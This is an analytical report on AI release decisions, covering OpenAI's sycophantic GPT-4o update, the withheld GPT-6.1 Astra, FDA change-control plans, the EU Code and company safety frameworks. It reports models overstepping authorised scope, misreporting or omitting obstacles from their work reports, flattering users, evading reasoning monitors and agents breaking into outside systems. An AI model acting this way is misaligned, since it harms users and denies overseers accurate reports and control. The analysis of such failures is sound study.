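In its three summer cards, Google mentions one release requirement, which is that each model meet child safety thresholds developed by expert teams. Google doesn't publish the thresholds or say whether they limit how far a model may fall below its predecessor. The cards list no acceptable loss for text or multilingual safety, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Google had planned to accept a loss as large as 5.4 points.

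OpenAI introduced tests that could block staff from using Astra-based models, but its description of them does not include a passing score. When reporting Astra's results on harmful requests with images, OpenAI dismisses a fall in the hate category as not statistically significant, which is another use of the no-detected-harm rule.

On monitorability, OpenAI says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour in tests carries over to new situations. It also says it would probably soon have much less confidence in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour if later models showed similar declines. This promise is the closest the card comes to setting a tolerance, but it applies to future models, has an exception, and specifies no number. OpenAI could make it a usable release criterion by publishing a minimum detection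 rate on a fixed set of tests before it trains the next model.

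## OpenAI's GPT-4o update of 2025 and its withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, despite doubts among its own testers, then withdrew it within days because the model's behaviour had got worse. In September 2026, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the intended successor to GPT-6 Astra, for the same reason. In both cases the gain and the regression may have had the same cause, which would make it harder to treat the gain as compensation for the regression.

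### An update that users liked

The update made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company connects this behaviour to risks for users' mental health.

OpenAI combined several changes in the GPT-4o update, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with a weighted set of reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

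The combined model then went through four kinds of review:

| Review | What it covered | Result for the update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers thought it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | No block |
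| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

None of these reviews included a metric for sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance. But OpenAI had not made that research part of its release process, so a non-compensation gate would have missed the problem.

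The user trial was misleading. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in their raters, so that answers look better without being better. A user who enjoys flattery gives it a thumbs-up, and the trial counts the harm as a benefit. Small trials also miss rare harm. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If an update pushed one user in 100,000 towards a dangerous decision, it would affect 5,000 people a week, but a trial with 50,000 users would probably include none of them.

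In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with users who tire of flattery, but it would do less for someone who comes to depend on a flattering chatbot and stays satisfied for years.

### When testers' doubts should stop a release

OpenAI had to weigh good metrics for its GPT-4o update against vague doubts from some testers. These testers did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. The company released the update because trial users had responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

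The choice was less obviously wrong beforehand than in hindsight. Suppose one update in ten is harmful, and testers have doubts about 80 percent of harmful updates and 20 percent of harmless ones. An update that testers doubt then has about a 31 percent chance of being harmful, so a developer that rejected every such update would mostly be rejecting harmless ones.

But OpenAI could have delayed the update to investigate. It expected changes so subtle that it did not announce them proactively, so users would have lost little by waiting a week. A 31 percent chance of harm seems ample reason to wait.

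OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback stopped further flattery but could not undo any decisions people had made on the model's advice.

OpenAI then promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It also committed to blocking launches based on qualitative signals, even when user trials look good. It promised to test for sycophancy, let volunteers try updates early, and list known limitations with each update.

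The promise about qualitative signals is sensible but hard to enforce. OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object, how serious their concern must be, or who decides. A developer can set a metric's tolerance in advance, but a tester's judgment that a model seems "slightly off" can still be disputed the day before launch. One workable version would be to pause the release after any serious objection until someone has designed and run a test for that concern.

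### What got better and worse in GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release, and OpenAI confirmed this on September 28.

GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", which includes giving up when a task becomes hard, according to NDTV Profit. But it was worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its authorised scope. Digital Trends reports that it could continue with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used external tools or services when this could be unsafe. It was also less reliable in explaining what it had done.

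OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said of the decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and on how it reported its work to users.

The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the regressions were in two safety evaluations, which it does not identify. One may be a test that OpenAI built after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. On the test's difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 percent of the time when it ran without production safeguards. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra never did, so a successor could only match that result or do worse.

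Overstepping and misreporting are more dangerous together. Suppose an agent oversteps in 1 percent of tasks and leaves this out of its report in 10 percent of those cases. It then oversteps without telling the user in 1 task out of 1,000. A release gate that allowed both rates to double would allow this to rise to 4 in 1,000, so a developer should also measure how often the two failures occur in the same task.

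OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, although it could have defended a release by pointing to safeguards outside the model, as it did for GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that its production safeguards would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, a conclusion it drew from later tests. A stricter standard makes sense for an agent that acts on other people's systems, because going back to an older model does not recover deleted files or undo a data leak.

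### How persistence can cause both changes

An agent that meets an obstacle can stop, ask the user, find a permitted way around it, or use something it has no permission to use. Training that rewards finished tasks makes stopping less common. Unless the training also penalizes forbidden workarounds, it can make them more common along with the permitted ones. In a simple model,

rate of overstepping = p × s

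where p is the share of obstacles at which the agent keeps going without asking, and s is the share of those attempts that go beyond its permission. If p rises from 50 to 75 percent while s stays at 2 percent, overstepping rises from 1 to 1.5 percent of obstacles. The agent has become no worse at choosing between permitted and forbidden workarounds, but it commits half as many violations again. In practice, s might rise too, because an agent is especially likely to give up on tasks that have no permitted solution.

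The same training could make reports less truthful. If the agent's score depends partly on its own account, a report that leaves out a failure can earn a higher reward than an honest one.

Jain's comments to the Journal fit this explanation. According to Digital Trends, Jain said that keeping an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles remains difficult. But OpenAI had not established the cause when it cancelled the release. Jain said the company would look for the root cause, keep the same base model, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

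There is also evidence that developers can avoid the trade-off. GPT-6 Astra was more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol and overstepped much less in OpenAI's tests. More persistence does not necessarily lead to more violations, but developers that train for it should still expect violations and test for them.

A common cause means that part of the measured gain may not be a gain at all. In an invented example, each version attempts 1,000 hard tasks:

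| | Incumbent | Candidate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 600 | 700 | +100 |
| Completed by overstepping | 5 | 60 | +55 |
| Completed within permission | 595 | 640 | +45 |

More than half of the apparent improvement comes from work the agent was not allowed to do. A weighted mean of the completion rate and a scope score would count those 55 tasks as gains in one metric and losses in the other. The GPT-4o trial had a similar flaw, because users' approval of flattery counted towards the update's success. Developers can correct the completion metric by giving no credit for a task in which the agent oversteps, much as NAVSIM does for a scene with a collision.

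Choosing among several candidates makes the problem worse. If a developer trains ten versions and keeps the one that completes the most tasks, it will tend to pick one that oversteps often. The developer should therefore expect more candidates chosen this way to fail the scope test than if task completion and overstepping were unrelated.

The link also weakens the argument for releasing a model now and repairing it later, which assumes that the repair will keep most of the gain. If more persistence caused the violations, training the agent to stop and ask could bring back some of the laziness. The fair comparison is then between the incumbent and the repaired candidate, which may be only slightly better.

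### The models OpenAI released next

OpenAI did not cancel every model in the 6.1 series. On October 26, it published the *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a system card for GPT-6.1 Terra with sections on respecting warnings and avoiding deception of users.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes the model as its most capable for complex professional projects. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's finding that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work.

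So OpenAI released a model that was still worse than GPT-6 Astra at one kind of truthful reporting, the general area in which GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short. The new model may have been a large improvement on GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders cannot tell without the cancelled model's scores. Omitting an obstacle may be less serious than misstating which actions the agent took, but it still matters if, for example, the user deploys software without knowing that the agent could not run the tests.

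GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognizing tests and, in some experiments, was better at evading monitors of its reasoning. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards, argues that similar alignment scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. His argument is plausible if the model behaves better when it detects a test, as GPT-6 Astra may have done.

OpenAI's advice to developers suggests how the company now tries to keep a model working without letting it skip asking for permission. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* describes suggested instructions for the model to make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working. It should stop to ask if the task's scope changes a lot, if it is blocked, or if the user has to make a decision, and check before doing anything irreversible or destructive. Developers can also let the model send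 a question and continue with work that does not depend on the answer. Asking then delays the work less, which should weaken the trade-off between persistence and permission, although these measures depend on the model recognizing when it needs permission.

### A fixed limit or a judgement

The public accounts give no test scores or thresholds for GPT-6.1 Astra, and they do not establish whether OpenAI withheld it for failing a fixed rule or on an overall judgement. Jain's reference to a "bar" suggests a minimum standard, while the reference to a trade-off suggests people weighed the results.

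The comparison with GPT-6 Astra does not show which rule OpenAI used, since a model can do worse than its predecessor and still meet a minimum standard. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra makes it unlikely that OpenAI withholds every model with a measured regression in truthful reporting. It could have set a minimum standard, tolerated some regression, or judged the results as a whole.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's 2025 promises influenced its decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. Blocking a launch because of deception is consistent with those promises, but OpenAI had measured the model's regressions. The case therefore did not test the harder promise, which was to block a launch over testers' doubts even when the metrics look good.

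### Incidents and public pressure

OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious that September. Engadget reports that, besides attacking Hugging Face, the company's agents had broken into Australia's public health insurance system, targeted websites of two US government agencies, and posted ChatGPT users' images on photo-sharing sites more than 50 times. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. These events would have made it hard to defend releasing an agent that was more likely to exceed its permissions, even if it had improved overall.

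OpenAI had commercial reasons both to release GPT-6.1 Astra and to withhold it. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock market listings and might end up with different release schedules because of how they handled safety. Either a scandal or falling behind could hurt a listing. OpenAI cancelled the model a day before its annual developer conference, which left it with less to announce there, but it already had a strong product to sell in GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old.

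Another possibility is that OpenAI could not repair the model in time. Days earlier, it had paused training and other work involving tool use for its most capable systems, after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions. Fixing an agent's behaviour normally requires that kind of training. The pause may have turned a delay of a few weeks into a cancellation, though the only reason OpenAI has given is the safety results.

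These explanations are compatible with OpenAI's own. If the company had only wanted to look careful, it could have announced a delay without admitting that its new model was more deceptive. It also released GPT-6.1 Terra four weeks later, which is evidence against a general halt in response to bad publicity, although Terra may have carried less risk. The most plausible effect of the incidents was to make OpenAI less willing to accept a regression in the behaviour that had caused them. In that case, it might have accepted the same test scores a few months earlier. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to publish the limit it applied and when it set that limit.

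## Written rules for medical AI updates, the EU Code of Practice and company safety policies

Regulators and AI companies have written general rules for release decisions that differ on whether a benefit elsewhere can excuse a worse safety result. For medical AI in the United States, a benefit can excuse a small loss if the manufacturer and the regulator agreed beforehand on how large the loss could be. The EU's code for general-purpose models allows release only if the risk is acceptable, and it gives benefits no explicit role in judging that. Company policies mostly set limits on dangerous capabilities, but several allow weaker safeguards because of what competitors do.

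### Change control plans for medical devices

Manufacturers normally need a new authorization from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before changing a medical device in a way that could significantly affect its safety. This is a burden for makers of AI software, who may want to retrain it often. Since December 2022, the law has allowed them to submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can release the updates it describes without seeking another authorization.

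The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) explains what a plan should contain. The manufacturer describes each planned change and how it will train and test the new version, and assesses the benefits and risks. For each change, it specifies performance metrics, acceptance criteria and statistical tests in advance. If an update misses its criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and not release the update.

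The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers can propose another approach. But once the FDA has authorized a plan, departing from it generally makes the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the agency can seize the product or seek an injunction. The plan's acceptance criteria therefore have much more legal force than a promise in a model card.

One way a failed update can still reach patients is through a retest, which the manufacturer may run if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. A retest is sensible if, for example, a hospital supplied mislabelled images, but supporters of a release have an incentive to blame an unrelated cause.

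The manufacturer can also submit the update for ordinary review, where the FDA can consider its benefits and risks afresh. If an update misses a criterion, the manufacturer therefore cannot decide alone to release it, but the update is not permanently banned.

### Fewer false alarms and more missed emergencies

Medical tests often have to balance sensitivity, the share of real problems they detect, against specificity, the share of harmless cases they do not flag. One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms.

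The plan requires a statistically significant fall in the false-alarm rate and sensitivity within a fixed non-inferiority margin of the original device's. It therefore allows sensitivity to fall slightly while specificity rises. The FDA uses letters instead of actual rates, so the table uses invented rates for 100,000 days of monitoring, with an emergency on 2,000 of them.

| | Original | Retrained | Change |
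|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 94% | −1 point |
| Missed emergencies | 100 | 120 | +20 |
| False-alarm rate on other days | 10% | 5% | −5 points |
| False alarms | 9,800 | 4,900 | −4,900 |

With a margin of 2 points and enough data, the retrained version would pass. The hospital would have 245 fewer false alarms for each additional missed emergency.

This exchange could make patients safer, because staff who hear many false alarms may stop responding quickly. If nurses respond in time to 90 percent of the original device's real alarms, 85.5 percent of emergencies get a prompt response (0.95 × 0.90). The retrained version does better if nurses respond in time to more than about 91 percent of its real alarms. A test on recorded signals cannot show whether nurses will do so. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider whether users need to interact with the device during testing.

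The margin also creates a loophole. Software like this typically calculates a risk score and sounds an alarm when the score exceeds a cut-off. Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but increases missed emergencies. A manufacturer could therefore pass without making the model any better at recognizing emergencies, by raising the cut-off until the extra missed emergencies used up most of the margin. Reviewers could check for this by comparing the false-alarm rates of the two versions at the same sensitivity.

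The plan compares every update with the original device, so declines across successive updates cannot add up to more than the margin. The FDA also recommends testing each new version against the most recent one.

### How the conditions differ between devices

The FDA's other examples set different conditions on the metrics that the manufacturer is not trying to improve.

| Device | Planned gain | Condition on other metrics |
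|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor | Fewer false alarms | Sensitivity stays within a margin of the original |
| Shoulder ultrasound | Better detection of abnormalities | Sensitivity and specificity must both improve |
| Cancer imaging | Faster detection of lesions | Sensitivity and specificity stay above fixed levels |
| Feeding-tube X-rays | Higher sensitivity to misplaced tubes | None stated for specificity |

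Under the ultrasound plan, which is the strictest, an update that greatly improved sensitivity but left specificity unchanged would fail. The cancer imaging plan allows a faster version to be less accurate, as long as accuracy does not fall below a fixed minimum. If sensitivity were 95 percent and the minimum were 90, a faster version could miss twice as many lesions and still pass. In the FDA's example, however, the new version was 20 percent faster with statistically equivalent accuracy.

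The feeding-tube software moves X-rays that seem to show a misplaced tube to the front of a radiologist's queue. A version that flagged every X-ray would have perfect sensitivity but would leave the queue in its original order. A real plan would therefore need a limit on false flags. The FDA warns that its examples omit much of the detail it expects. Elsewhere, it asks how manufacturers will test that a gain on one metric does not cause "unacceptable degrading performance in another". "Unacceptable" implies that some loss is acceptable, and the manufacturer has to define how much before it sees the results.

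A new capability may need new approval even if nothing else about the device gets worse. In one scenario, retraining the intensive-care software leaves sensitivity and false alarms unchanged but lets it predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer cannot add this to the device's approved uses without a new submission, because the plan did not include a way to test it. As with the claim policies discussed earlier, evidence for one claim does not support another.

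So benefits do matter under this system, but mainly when the FDA reviews the plan, before anyone knows how the next version will score.

The approach depends on knowing what an update is supposed to change. The FDA wants each plan to contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, which is easier for an alarm than for a chatbot. The developer of a language model couldn't list everything that retraining might alter. It could still set criteria for a few critical metrics, but meeting them would be weaker evidence about the rest of the model's behaviour.

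### Acceptable risk in the EU Code of Practice

*Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the final text of the EU's code for general-purpose AI models. Zacherl was one of the vice-chairs who led work on its Safety and Security chapter. Developers can voluntarily use the Code to show that they are meeting their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The safety chapter is for models with "systemic risk", and its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the obligations it covers.

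Such a company must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk that the Code specifies. The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities, and can also refer to its tendencies or to estimates of risk. At least one tier must be one the model has not reached. The company then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, and it "will only proceed" with developing, selling or using the model if the risk is acceptable.

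The company must find each risk acceptable, as well as the overall risk. It therefore cannot excuse an unacceptable risk of biological attacks by showing that its model has become less useful for hacking. But the Code lets a risk rise as long as it remains acceptable.

The EU Code of Practice mentions benefits in its preamble but not in its rules for accepting risk. The preamble encourages methods that reduce risk while preserving useful capabilities, such as reducing biosecurity risks without unduly limiting biomedical research. This supports choosing a precise safeguard over a crude one, but it does not justify accepting more risk.

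But the Code does not define "acceptable", and each company writes its own criteria. A company that valued its model's medical uses could set a tier a little higher than it otherwise would. It would have to justify the tier to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these models, and could not simply cite the medical uses. However, the Code can't stop those uses from influencing the company's choice of tier.

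### Safety margins and updated models

The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for the model becoming more capable after the assessment, tests failing to bring out its full ability, and people getting around its safeguards. Suppose a company's tier begins at a 50 percent success rate on a set of hacking tasks, and its model scores 44 percent. If earlier tests underestimated the company's models by up to 8 percentage points, the company should allow for a true rate as high as 52 percent and treat the model as having reached the tier.

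A safety margin has the opposite effect to a tolerance, because it blocks some models that appear to be within the limit. The Code sets no minimum size for the margin, so a company could satisfy the wording with a very small one if the AI Office accepted its reasons.

A company must update its report on a model if it has reason to believe its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. Further training, access to new tools, or more computing power per answer can be grounds for an update. If the company changed the model deliberately, it must complete a full assessment before releasing the change, though it may reuse parts of the old assessment that are still valid. For its most capable models, it must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

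A better average score can therefore trigger a new assessment. A large gain in coding may change what an attacker could do with the model, even if every safety score has also improved. By contrast, a rise in ordinary policy violations, like the one Google reported for Gemini 3.8 Flash, would block a release under this chapter only if it made a systemic risk unacceptable.

The Code compares new models with older ones in one respect, giving a company fewer duties if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For example, the company need not give outside evaluators the usual access for monitoring the relevant risk after release. But it must show that the older model qualifies as a "safe reference model", so being no worse than a dangerous predecessor is not enough.

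Under this procedure, the company decides whether to release a model and does not need the AI Office's approval first. The Office receives the company's report by the release date, or up to 15 business days later if the company first sends an interim version and the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith.

### OpenAI's thresholds and competitor clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could create new risks of severe harm in three areas that include biology and chemistry. A model that reaches a High or Critical threshold needs safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the requirements for minimizing that risk as stronger than before.

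Under these thresholds, a model's improvement can count against releasing it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported "significant advancements in agentic coding and cybersecurity" in GPT-6 Astra. Those advances would raise the model's benchmark average, but they were also a reason for stricter controls, because they helped lead OpenAI to conclude that it could not rule out Critical capabilities.

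A capability threshold is much less useful for detecting worse behaviour. A model can become more deceptive without becoming more capable, so the threshold alone would not catch the regressions that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with risk tiers that also cover harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says the document shows how its practices align with the EU Code and a California law, and that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face, describes work on stronger monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training. Axios reported the same month that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

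OpenAI's 2025 framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Under the framework, OpenAI must confirm that the release happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

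The last condition may not protect much. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 percent of misuse and a competitor's stop 80 percent. OpenAI could let its own fall to 81 percent and still be more protective than the competitor, although 19 times as much misuse would get through as before. Protection therefore depends mostly on the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

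### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

A footnote in Anthropic's 2024 policy already contained a similar exception. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because its models would then add little to the total risk.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24 and has a separate appendix for commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, still includes the appendix.

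The revision relies more on disclosure. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it continues to develop and deploy its models. The company also sets public safety goals, but says they are not "hard commitments". Since April, a trust that helps govern Anthropic has been able to request an outside review of these reports. The reviewers may find that a risk is too high, but their finding does not automatically stop the release.

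Each report assesses both the overall risk and the marginal risk, the amount Anthropic's own models add. Publishing both is valuable because a company's share of the risk may be small even when the total is alarming.

### Benefit and competitor clauses at other companies

In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind set critical capability levels for its models. It also warned that its adoption of the framework's safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, since some safeguards do little good unless they are widespread.

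Meta's framework from the same month based its thresholds on whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic outcome, so a model that offered no more help than existing tools would not cross them. Meta also argued for considering benefits alongside risks when deciding whether to release a model.

xAI's framework of August 2025 was unusual in giving a number. The company would deploy a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. But xAI also allowed that the benefits of a release might outweigh the risk shown by a particular benchmark. Its example was a model that could help hackers but would help defenders more.

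That is the clearest answer among these companies to whether a benefit can excuse a bad safety result. The argument is reasonable when the benefit prevents the same kind of harm, as with fewer false alarms in intensive care. It would be much weaker if the benefit were unrelated, such as faster spreadsheet work from a model that also helps hackers. Even if the model helps defenders, the company would need evidence that they will use it in time, since an attacker needs only one unpatched system.

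### When each company counts only the risk it adds

Developers have a good reason to consider what competitors have already released. If anyone can download a model that explains how to make a particular weapon, another model's refusal to explain it may protect nobody. Withholding a model with good safeguards could also lead people to use one with worse safeguards.

The problem is that every company can reason this way. In an invented example, the first release of a dangerous capability adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, and each later release adds 0.1 points because attackers already have one source. A rule that lets each company add up to 0.2 points would block only the first release. If a careless company makes that release anyway, the next ten companies can follow without breaking the rule, and together they add another percentage point.

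The argument for a competitor clause is also stronger for some harms than for others. Weapon instructions are equally useful to an attacker whatever their source, so a second source may add little risk. But an agent that deletes files without permission harms the customers of the company that released it, and a competitor's agent that does the same doesn't reduce that harm. A competitor clause therefore makes little sense for regressions like those in GPT-6.1 Astra.

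### Absolute limits and comparisons with the incumbent

An absolute limit sets a minimum level of safety for a model, while a relative rule checks whether the model is worse than the one it would replace. In the invented cases below, the absolute limit is 5 percent unsafe answers, and the relative rule allows a rise of up to 0.5 percentage points.

| Unsafe answers, incumbent | Unsafe answers, candidate | Absolute limit | Relative rule |
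|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.5% | Release | Keep incumbent |
| 3.0% | 3.2% | Release | Release |
| 12.0% | 9.0% | Keep incumbent | Release |
| 12.0% | 12.4% | Keep incumbent | Release |

Under the absolute limit, a model's rate of unsafe answers could rise from 0.5 to 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and then 4.5 percent over four updates. Each update would pass, although the final rate would be nine times the original. A single update could also take a model almost to the limit, as with GPT-6 Luna's rise to 4.9 percent on cybersecurity requests.

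If 4.5 percent is safe enough, a developer may reasonably accept a rate closer to the limit in exchange for a more useful model. But developers seldom know exactly where serious harm begins, and a steady rise towards the limit reduces the margin that protects against having set it too high. A sudden rise is also a warning that something in training has gone wrong, even if the new rate is still acceptable.

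A relative rule would catch the rise, but it can protect an incumbent that was never safe. The incumbent may predate the rule, or its developer may have released it before anyone tested for the relevant harm, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. If the incumbent's unsafe rate is 12 percent, a candidate at 12.4 percent passes. A candidate that cuts the rate to 2 percent could fail because it gets slightly worse on another critical metric, which would leave the public with the more dangerous model.

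The same rate of unsafe answers can also become more dangerous over time. If two models each answer 3 percent of requests for help with hacking, but only the newer one writes attacks that work, they score the same under the relative rule. Capability thresholds like OpenAI's would be more likely to detect the added danger.

Relative rules might also lead a company to hold back a safety improvement until it is sure that later models can match it, because each release sets the standard for the next. A careless competitor would only have to match its own poor record. A fixed reference model partly avoids this problem because a good release does not raise the standard.

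Applying both rules to candidates would block the gradual rise as well as the candidate at 12.4 percent. It would also block the candidate that reduces unsafe answers from 12 to 9 percent, leaving people with the worse model. The developer can avoid this by applying the absolute limit to the incumbent too. The EU Code covers models already on the market, and its options for responding to unacceptable risk include restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. If the developer can't withdraw the incumbent immediately, replacing it with the safer candidate would reduce harm in the meantime, even though neither is safe enough to keep.
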